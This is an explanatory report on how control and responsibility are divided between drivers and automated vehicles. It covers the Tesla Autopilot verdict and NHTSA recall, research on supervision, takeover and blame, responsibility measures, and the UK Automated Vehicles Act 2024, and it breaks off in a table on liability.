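Tesla's share was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Before the trial, Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

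Tesla claims that an agreement made before the trial limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek (2026), another electric-car news site. If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million, and the total to roughly $170 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, as the plaintiffs' lawyers say, the limit would be $387 million and the punitive damages would stand.

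Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objected to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award.

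Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weaker, because a company can be less at fault for a crash than the driver and still have behaved badly enough to be punished. Tesla's advertising and the easily reset strikeouts are important evidence on whether it behaved that badly.

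### The investigation and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating the same weakness across Tesla's whole fleet in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, the NHTSA report that closed the investigation in April 2024, counted 467 relevant crashes, in which 14 people died and 54 were injured.

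In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. In the other 145, it left the road on a slippery surface. Investigators found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

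These figures show that many drivers failed to supervise in the same way, which makes it harder to treat McGee as an exception. They are not enough to judge whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall, because they include no comparison with the distance driven or with similar cars without Autopilot.

Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023. It remotely sent them a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from suitable highways, and suspended the use of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update changed how control was divided between driver and car, and Tesla could have sent something like it before 2019. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in 2024 into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers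 could easily reverse part of the remedy.

Since 2024, Tesla has sold its more capable system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It can make turns and handle junctions on city streets. A cabin camera monitors the driver, who must still watch the road and remains responsible. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that cars using this system had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. In February 2026, Tesla avoided a suspension of its California sales after it stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

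### Why supervising is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. They also install a machine because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check it. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention tends to fade within half an hour. Their skills also fade if they rarely practise, but they need extra skill when the machine fails, because something unusual is probably happening.

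An inattentive driver loses situation awareness, researchers' term for noticing the relevant things on the road, understanding them, and anticipating what will happen next. Automation doesn't always reduce it. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which motivated drivers became more aware of their surroundings, probably because the car had relieved them of routine work. But drivers have little reason to stay motivated when the system is reliable. In one experiment, drivers braked later in a critical situation if their automation had always worked than if it had worked half the time.

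Drivers can also lose track of which mode the car is in and make a mode error, an action that would be right in a different mode. McGee may have made one if he expected Autopilot to brake while he pressed the accelerator, since pressing it overrode the braking. The 111 crashes after accidental disengagement look like the same type of error, since the drivers may have believed that Autosteer was still on.

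Even an alert driver needs time to take over. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. At 62 mph a car travels about 75 metres in that time, and about 116 metres if the driver takes one standard deviation longer. Designers have to allow more than the average time, because slower drivers would otherwise reach the hazard before taking over.

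Such results may also overstate how well real drivers take over. Many of the experiments took place in simulators, where participants know that someone is observing them. The car also often gave a clear signal to take over, whereas McGee said he received none. Researchers usually stop timing at the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals, even though that movement may be clumsy or wrong.

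### Guiding torque or a full handover

These problems led de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, three researchers in the Netherlands, to debate whether drivers should trade control with the car at all. They argued about it in front of their students for ten years before publishing the debate.

Abbink blames the problems on the decision to trade control. He wants the car to guide the driver through the steering wheel. The automation works out where the car should go and applies a light turning force in that direction. The driver feels this force and can follow it or push against it without switching the guidance off. Researchers call this haptic shared control, and it is shared control in the strict sense. Abbink compares it to riding a horse, where rider and animal sense each other's intentions through small forces.

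He mainly argues that the driver never leaves the task. A driver with both hands on the wheel can feel the guidance weaken or pull the wrong way and correct it immediately. In a 2008 simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers sharing the steering stayed on the road, while all those who had handed it over ran off the road.

Abbink also objects to carmakers selling systems that encourage drivers to disengage and then holding drivers responsible for every failure. People in experiments also tend to blame the driver. He argues that as long as drivers must be ready to intervene at any moment, the design should keep them steering.

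De Winter replies that this keeps the driver attentive but also preserves the driver's mistakes. The measured gains are also small. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers strayed on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with guidance. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could offset some of the benefit. The researchers prevented the increase in speed by weakening the guidance at higher speeds.

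Guiding torque can also work against the driver, for example when the driver wants to change lanes and the program is steering to stay in the lane. Drivers who find this unpleasant may switch the system off. When a driver follows the program's intended path closely, the torque can become too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on. De Winter considers the 2008 experiment unrepresentative because a complete failure just before a bend is so rare.

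De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. The car avoided the pedestrian every time automatic steering worked correctly, but with guiding torque, some drivers resisted the correct movement and crashed. He uses these results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 990 and into danger in 10. His estimates are 10 collisions with fully automatic steering, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

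The estimate depends on the assumed 99% reliability, although de Winter calculates that automatic steering would still do better at 75%. The estimate also concerns a manoeuvre that lasts a few seconds and needs no supervision beforehand. Abbink wants to exclude such emergency systems from the debate because no driver relies on them to drive the car. De Winter accuses him of removing an inconvenient counterexample. On Autopilot, Abbink's argument is stronger. Automatic braking is worth installing because it can rescue a driver in an emergency, but that is little evidence of whether a driver can supervise for an hour.

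Petermeijer, who takes the middle position, points out that imperfect automation is annoying whether drivers hand over the steering or share it. In a test-track study, he and colleagues programmed a car to pass uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers who had handed over the steering took it back, which switched the automation off, while those who shared it had to push against the automation's torque. The drivers preferred sharing. Petermeijer also doubts that hands on the wheel guarantee attention, because a driver could get used to the torque and stop concentrating.

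He proposes choosing between sharing and trading control by the complexity of the surroundings and the time available. The car and driver would share control on unpredictable roads and trade it where the car can warn the driver early or bring itself to safety, which is much the same division as Abbink and colleagues reached in 2018. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, which trades control, was at that time limited to certain motorways and 60 km/h, and gave the driver ten seconds to respond. In dense city traffic even sharing may fail, and the driver should steer alone.

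All three regard a fully autonomous car as a desirable goal. Abbink also accepts trading control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is active. UK law supports this shift in responsibility by giving the person in the driving seat immunity for how the car drives itself. They still disagree, mostly about how soon automation will be able to handle ordinary roads.

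The road in Key Largo was poorly suited to traded control by Petermeijer's test, because it had a junction that the system could not handle and McGee got no advance warning. Guiding torque would not have stopped the car at the sign either, but McGee would have had to keep steering, and bending down would have felt risky straight away.

### A rule for switching control

If people and machines do trade control, someone has to decide when it should change hands. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, offer a mathematical rule. It assumes that person and machine want the same result and that only one of them is in control at a time. In its simplest form, while the machine is in control, the rule needs four numbers:

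- D is the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the person. Cost here includes both errors and effort.
- h is the cost to the person of taking over, such as the interruption and the mental effort.
- a is the cost of a request by the machine to hand over.
- p is the probability that the person will actually take over when the machine has not asked.

An override saves D, but only with probability p, so its expected benefit is p × D. It is worthwhile if this is at least h, which means D ≥ h/p. A handover that the machine requests always succeeds in this model, but costs a on top of h. The added certainty is worth (1 − p) × D, so the request pays off when D > a/(1 − p). Provided that p is high enough, there are three possible outcomes:

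| Extra cost of machine control | Best action |
|---|---|
| D < h/p | The machine keeps control. |
| h/p ≤ D ≤ a/(1 − p) | The person overrides the machine. |
| D > a/(1 − p) | The machine requests a handover and the person takes control. |

The middle row applies only if h/p is no greater than a/(1 − p), which rearranges to:

p ≥ h/(h + a)

In the paper's example, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, so an unrequested override can be the best choice only if p is at least 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If p is 0.7, the boundaries are 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 and 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67, and the person should override if D is 0.5. The paper advises designers not to count on the person when p is below 0.6, and instead to alert the person or make taking over easier.

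The software can estimate p from how often the person has intervened before. McGee's 23 strikeouts strongly suggested that p was low, though they didn't measure it directly. A system designed on this principle would have relied on him less after each strikeout, but Autopilot became fully available again as soon as he shifted out of park.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height. The average total penalty was 40.5, about 6% lower than when the simulated person always had control (43.2) and 11% lower than when the machine did (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which do not match its results. A cruder rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had the highest penalty, 55.3. No real person took part, and the researchers chose the values of p themselves.

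The rule also leaves the most contentious decision to whoever sets the penalties. A carmaker could apply the rule correctly and still get a system that seldom alerted the driver, if it assigned a high penalty to annoying alerts and a low one to rare collisions.

### Turning a duty to supervise into a test

An instruction to "remain attentive" is too vague for an engineer to build from or a regulator to check, but hazard analysis can make it more specific. Monkhouse adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for identifying accidents that could arise from the interaction of people and machines, even when no component breaks.

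She begins with a list of driving tasks, such as keeping in lane and avoiding obstacles. For each task, the analyst records who carries it out, who monitors it, and who keeps the vehicle safe. The analyst then picks out the actions that both the driver and the automation can influence, such as steering. For each action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it when it was not needed, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous case, including a driver's mistaken belief about what the car is doing.

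In one of Monkhouse's examples, a driver nudges the wheel by accident. The automation treats this as an override and stops steering, and the car drifts out of its lane. She derives two requirements from this. Designers must specify how hard and for how long a driver has to turn the wheel to cancel the system, and the car must make it obvious at all times whether it is steering. Engineers can test both requirements, and NHTSA's 111 accidental disengagements suggest they matter.

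The same method could turn the failures at Key Largo into requirements like these, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

| What could go wrong | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The driver uses automatic steering on a road with junctions. | The system does not start unless the car is on a divided highway with limited access. | Try to start it at 200 locations, half of them unsuitable. |
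| The driver resets the system after ignoring its warnings. | After a strikeout, the system stays off for at least an hour. | Shift into park and back, then restart the car. |
| The driver looks away while overriding the cruise control. | An alarm sounds if the driver's eyes leave the road for two seconds. | Measure the delay with volunteers on a closed track. |

The last requirement would need a camera that watches the driver's eyes, because force on the steering wheel does not show where a driver is looking. The two-second limit would need supporting evidence, including takeover times for slow drivers as well as average ones. A map error could defeat the first requirement, so the analyst would have to treat map errors as a further hazard.

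Under these requirements, McGee would still have to watch the road, but Tesla would also have duties that someone could check before a crash. It is less certain how well the method works in practice, because Monkhouse carried out most of the case studies herself and engineers still need to try it on a vehicle in development. She describes it as a proof of concept.

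## Experiments on who gets blamed when a person and a machine share control

When a driver and an automated car both fail to prevent a crash, people who read about it tend to blame the driver more. Experiments consistently find this bias, but its size varies greatly between them. The size matters because jurors come from the same public as the participants, and a manufacturer that expects drivers to be blamed has less reason to improve its cars.

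### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with invented crashes. In the first, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a monitor, whose job was to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either role could belong to a person or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot resembles the arrangement in which a machine drives and a person monitors. Toyota's Guardian, which can override a human driver in an emergency, resembles the reverse. The researchers use the term "shared control" broadly, to cover all these arrangements.

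Each participant read two stories about one type of car. In one story, the main driver correctly stays in lane, but the monitor steers into the next lane and kills a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the monitor fails to swerve, so both have made a mistake. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each of the two was and how far each had caused the death. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages of these ratings:

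| Main driver | Monitor | Only the monitor erred (main driver / monitor) | Both erred (main driver / monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21 / 84 | 74 / 74 |
| Person | Machine | 19 / 84 | 78 / 53 |
| Machine | Person | 16 / 87 | 57 / 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 / 81 | 68 / 69 |

When only the monitor made a mistake, participants blamed it heavily whether it was a person or a machine. When both partners made a mistake, participants blamed a machine less if its partner was a person (53 or 57 points) than if its partner was another machine (68 or 69). They blamed a person about the same amount whether the partner was a person or a machine.

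The second experiment added cars with a single driver. A fully automated car received 76 points of blame for failing to swerve, compared with 60 or 49 when it shared control with a person. Even a passenger in the fully automated car received 33. Some participants seem to assign a little blame to anyone involved, so a low rating may not mean they thought the person had done something wrong.

Participants in the first two experiments rated people and machines as about equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's skill does not explain the difference. The researchers do not settle on a cause, but one possibility is that people find a voluntary choice a more satisfying explanation of an event than a physical process.

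In both experiments, the person received about 17 points more blame than the machine when both erred. The gap was about 4 points in the third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. In the fourth, 375 people read realistic mock newspaper articles, and the gap was about 11 points. The polling firm YouGov then repeated that test with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap fell to 2.6 points.

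The YouGov result is the best guide to what the American public thinks. The bias is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and 33 of 40 demographic subgroups leaned the same way, although these overlap. But it is small, at 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will tend to let manufacturers off when driver and car both err, and suggest that federal rules may be needed to make shared-control cars safe. The first two experiments support this much better than the last one. Jurors also hear expert witnesses and instructions from a judge, which can reduce such biases. The Key Largo jury put most of the fault on the driver, as the researchers would expect, but also found Tesla partly at fault.

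### Drivers who had little chance to react

Awad's participants read that the person had failed to act, but not whether the person could have acted in time. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) looked at this question in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Abbink, who argued earlier for keeping drivers at the wheel, is one of the researchers.

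They recruited 250 people with driving licences through an online platform and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story. A partially automated car drives well for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. The versions differ only in what the driver was doing beforehand:

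- watching the road with full attention
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- wondering briefly what to have for dinner
- reading news articles for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans.

Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were. They understood that distraction makes a takeover harder, rating distracted drivers more than 30 points lower on awareness than attentive ones, and lower on ability.

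How able participants thought the driver was barely affected whom they held responsible. A driver they rated 10 points less able received only 0.7 points less responsibility. That difference could easily be chance, and even at the upper end of the margin of error it would be 2.3 points. The car received an estimated 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 less. Participants held distracted drivers more responsible than attentive ones, but made no clear distinction between a driver who chose to look for a podcast and one whose mind wandered.

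Beckers and colleagues consider this unfair. They apply the rule from the HAVEit framework that responsibility should not exceed ability, and argue that some of the blame should move to the manufacturer when automation makes drivers less able to react.

Many participants justified blaming the driver by saying that the driver had chosen to use the car, knew it could fail, and had a duty to supervise it. This is a reasonable argument for blaming the driver who was listening to a podcast, just as we blame a drunk driver for slow reactions. It is much weaker for the driver who was daydreaming, because long periods of supervision make people's minds wander involuntarily. It hardly applies to the driver who was watching the road.

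The researchers did not tell participants how hard it is to supervise automation, so better-informed people might judge differently. Of the 250 recruits, 137 had never driven a partially automated car and another 64 had rarely driven one. Their median age was 25. The printed summary of the scenario in which the driver daydreams about a holiday says the driver was inattentive for "a few seconds", although the researchers meant it to represent a long distraction. If participants saw the same wording, the comparison between short and long distractions is less reliable.

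The gap between driver and machine is far larger here than in any of Awad's experiments. One likely reason is that Awad's machine makes a mistake, while Beckers's car detects its limits and signals for help, so participants may have thought it worked as it should. The samples and questions also differed. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributed without an experiment that changes only the car's behaviour.

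It is also uncertain how far these results apply beyond cars. Awad and colleagues suspect that doctors, judges and soldiers who work with machines would face similar judgements, but did not test this. Their stories fix each party's role before the trip begins, whereas in many systems control moves back and forth during a task. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on robots whose control shifts in this way and reported that few, if any, studies had examined how the shifts affect responsibility.

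### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the same pattern appears after real accidents. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators judged it by the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers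 had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident but chose not to shut the reactor down.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The stall became so severe that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. Airbus had already begun to replace the sensors on this model, but American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

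Elish adds that certification can build this kind of blame into a system. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her account well. A self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Early headlines were about the car, but reporters turned to the safety driver after a video showed her glancing down just before the impact. The police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking had been disabled. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

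These cases show that a moral crumple zone can form, but not how often it does. Elish chose the cases herself, relied largely on news coverage, and did not examine legal liability. The operators also had different amounts of control. The Air France pilots had enough altitude and time to recover, as she acknowledges, and the safety driver's main job was to watch the road. It may therefore be fair to blame them in part, even if others deserved more blame.

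Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In the 1980s, a software error in the machine caused massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed soon after a highly publicised accident, and that blame also depends on whether they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

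Awad's first experiment supports the second condition. When a machine overrode a person who was driving correctly, participants gave the machine 84 points of blame and the person 19. Three of the four people convicted over Überlingen were managers, which also shows that blame can move up an organisation when a court has time to investigate.

*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7% of the crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% of other crashes. Speeding and fatigue were also more common in the crashes with automated cars. Reporters may look harder for a driver's mistake when the car is automated, or people who use automation may be more distracted, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. The reports gave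 only one contributing factor for about 80% of the crashes with automated cars and for a slightly higher share of other crashes, so journalists' preference for a single cause is not specific to automation.

### Measuring a person's share

Blame ratings show what people think about an operator, but not how much the operator actually influenced the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate this. They ask how well someone could predict the outcome from the machine's part alone. If the prediction would always be right, the person has added nothing. The more uncertainty remains, the larger the person's share:

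person's share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is everything the machine contributes, including its advice. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, a standard measure of uncertainty, and H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

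Suppose the heating provider's technician now has a program that recommends either shutting down a boiler or leaving it on. It recommends each equally often. The technician makes the final decision and departs from the advice 5% of the time, whichever way the advice goes. Both outcomes are then equally likely, so H(Z) = 1. The uncertainty that remains once the advice is known is:

H(Z|Y) = −0.05 · log₂(0.05) − 0.95 · log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286

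The technician's share is 0.286 / 1, or about 0.29. If the technician departs from the advice only 1% of the time, the share falls to about 0.08.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with an operator who makes the final decision. They calculate that the operator's share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. The share is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it, as long as the operator would make the same decisions either way. They therefore warn that a requirement to keep a human "in the loop" can make someone liable for results they hardly influence.

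The operator's share is larger when the operator and the machine weigh mistakes differently. For example, the share can rise to 40% or 50% if the machine is three times as good but the operator is much more reluctant to fire. A person with worse information can therefore still have a real influence by caring about different things.

The calculation assumes that operators are perfectly rational and know how reliable the machine is. It also averages over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular accident. Oddly, a technician who always did the opposite of the program's advice would get a share of 0, because the advice would still predict the outcome perfectly. A technician who checked every case carefully and always agreed would also get 0, the same share as one who approved everything without looking.

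The formula also leaves out the severity of the outcome and the person's duty to intervene. A cold flat and a gas explosion count the same, except where the stakes change how the person decides. A safety driver may need to act on only one trip in a hundred, but the driver's job is to act on that trip. Douer and Meyer call this assigned duty "role responsibility" and distinguish it from "causal responsibility", the person's influence on the result, which is all their formula measures.

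### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a different approach in 2018. They asked what has to be true for people to have meaningful control over a machine that acts alone. The term comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, summarises their two conditions:

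- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and intentions.
- Tracing means that at least one person is able to exert control over the system and bears moral responsibility for what it does.

Research on automated driving distinguishes between people close to the action, such as the driver, and more distant ones, such as designers and regulators. Designers can have control over a car they never sit in, because they decide how it will respond.

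The boiler example shows how this differs from Douer and Meyer's measure. On a frosty night, the program recommends shutting down a boiler because of an error code. The technician, who follows 99% of its recommendations, approves. The boiler turns out to be sound, and a sick resident spends the night in the cold. Douer and Meyer's formula gives the technician about 0.08 of the responsibility and attributes the rest to the machine, which cannot be held accountable.

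The system fails the tracking condition if the program reacts only to error codes, because the resident's need for heat is a relevant reason and has no effect on it. Whether anyone meets the tracing condition depends on details that the number leaves out:

- If the technician sees only the code and cannot tell a dangerous fault from a dirty sensor, tracing leads past the technician. It leads to the engineer or manager who knew the code was ambiguous and let the program rely on it.
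- If the technician has a second reading that shows the boiler is safe, knows how to use it, and approves without looking, tracing leads to the technician.

The technician's share is 0.08 in both cases. Tracing can therefore assign responsibility to someone whose measured share is almost zero, and even to an engineer whom the formula does not count separately.

The same reasoning applies to Beckers's drivers. The podcast listener knew about the duty to supervise and chose to look away. The daydreamer made no such choice and may not have known how easily supervision leads to daydreaming. The manufacturer had much better access to the research on this and still decided to rely on the driver, so under tracing it bears more of the responsibility than participants assigned to it.

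Tracing does not divide blame into the percentages that a court may need when several people meet the condition. In 2024, Calvert and colleagues proposed a score for how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control, but it does not yet divide blame among them. Tracing too far is also a risk, because if designers, regulators and society as a whole all count as having some control, each can blame the others.

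Sometimes nobody will meet the condition. If no technician, engineer or manager could have foreseen how the boiler program failed that night, tracing would not identify anyone to blame. It would show that the provider had put the program into use before anyone understood it well enough to take responsibility for it. That is a reason to restrict what the program may do until someone does understand it that well.

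## The UK's Automated Vehicles Act: writing the division of control into law

The jury in the Key Largo case divided the fault between driver and manufacturer more than six years after the crash, whereas Britain has tried to divide such fault in advance through the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act, which became law in May 2024, defines when a car counts as driving itself and who is responsible for the driving while it does. This is traded control, and the hardest cases arise when control passes between car and driver. By autumn 2026 ministers had not authorised any vehicle under the Act, and could not do so until Parliament had approved a statement of safety principles.

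### The problem the Law Commissions set out to solve

British traffic law assumes that every car has a human driver. Speeding and careless driving are offences committed by a driver, so when software drives, a court would have to convict either someone who was not driving or no one. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies which recommend changes to the law, spent four years on the problem and published their report, *Automated Vehicles*, in January 2022. They wrote that "the driver can no longer be the principal focus of accountability for road safety" (quoted in Autocar's *Law commissions outline legal proposals for self-driving cars*).

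They proposed a firm legal line between driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, and self-driving systems, where the person may look away and a company is responsible for how the car drives. A system that needs someone to watch the road counts as driver assistance, however rarely that person has to act. In Britain, a person in McGee's position, supervising an assisted car, therefore remains its driver in law.

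### The self-driving test

The Act draws this line with a test. A car passes if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and conditions, so the same car could pass on a dry motorway and fail in a town centre.

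Under the Act, a car drives "safely" if it drives to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The statement of safety principles explains what counts as acceptable. Its principles must be designed to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall.

This is a higher standard than being safer than the average driver. Suppose that 90 of every 100 drivers are careful and cause one crash per million miles, while the other ten are drunk, exhausted or reckless and cause 11. If they all drive the same distance, the average is:

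(90 × 1 + 10 × 11) ÷ 100 = 2 crashes per million miles

A car that causes 1.5 crashes per million miles is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one, so it would not meet the standard.

In June 2026 the government published a draft statement of ten safety principles, which National Law Review lists in *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. They describe behaviour, such as predicting hazards, adapting to the weather and recognising the system's own limits, and set no maximum crash rate. The trade association techUK supports this choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, and asks regulators to apply the principles flexibly. Behaviour may be easier to test than a crash rate. Serious crashes are rare, so a company might have to drive an enormous distance to prove that it met a numerical target,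 whereas an assessor can test on a track how a car reacts to a cyclist. But two assessors could watch the same car and disagree about whether it was careful.

Under one draft principle, cars should be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and other people at risk. Clinch and Chamberlayne's law firm objects in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this wording sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard it is supposed to express.

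### The company behind the car

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how the car drives itself. The Law Commissions expected this to be the manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture between them. The company designs the self-driving feature, puts the car forward for authorisation and then has general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps passing the self-driving test. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, explains that the company will need enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties.

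If the car breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the fault or require it to make amends. These sanctions are civil, but the company commits a crime if it misleads regulators about safety. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

The transport secretary can in some cases overrule the company on where and when its cars may drive themselves. The minister can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation with the company's agreement, or without it if the company has failed to meet a requirement, the car no longer passes the test, or the car has broken a traffic rule. In principle, a single violation, such as running a red light, is sufficient grounds for acting without the company's agreement.

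A suspension can take effect as soon as the government notifies the company, even if thousands of the affected cars are on the road. A user who could not reasonably have known about it keeps the same legal protection as before. The rules for software updates are less settled. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked when an update should require a new authorisation. The answer will determine how much a company can change the way an authorised car drives without the government's approval.

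### The person in the driving seat

While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives this person immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (McCormick, 2022), a barrister's summary of the original proposal, gives speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving as examples.

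Users-in-charge may take their eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if the car asks them to take over. They may not use a mobile phone. They must have a licence, be sober, stay awake and remain in the driving seat, and they keep a driver's other duties, such as arranging insurance and checking that any load is secure.

The immunity has four exceptions. It does not cover:

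- the driving after a transition demand has expired
- the position of a parked or stopped car that the user has chosen to leave
- unpaid tolls and road charges
- driving outside the authorised places or conditions, if the user has deliberately interfered with the car's equipment to make this possible, or knows that someone else has.

The last exception is narrow. McGee used Autopilot on a road Tesla had not designed it for, but he didn't have to tamper with anything to do so. If an authorised car in Britain allowed the same thing, its user would keep the immunity. This gives the company a strong reason to make the software enforce the limits.

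Users can also commit an offence by switching the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example with a bald tyre. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Users who climb into the back seat are no longer in a position to take control, so they lose the immunity for what the car does next, but the law still treats them as the driver.

### Vehicles with nobody in charge

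A driverless taxi may carry only passengers, or nobody, so the Act gives the user's remaining safety duties to a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The self-driving entity is still responsible for how the vehicle drives, and one company can hold both roles.

The Law Commissions wanted each operator to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing how it would keep its vehicles connected, train its staff, and deal with boredom and inattention among those overseeing vehicles that rarely need intervention. The Act leaves these details to regulations.

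Passengers have no duty to watch the road. It is an offence to use a vehicle on the road with neither a person able to drive it nor licensed oversight, but people have a defence if they could not reasonably have known the oversight was missing.

### One journey, minute by minute

Suppose a woman is travelling on a motorway at 70 mph in a car with an authorised self-driving feature, and the car gives her ten seconds to respond to a transition demand. The Act does not set the length of this period.

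Civil liability falls mainly under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims even if nobody was careless. It can then try to recover the money from anyone who was at fault, such as the company behind the car.

| Time | What happens | Criminal liability | Civil liability |
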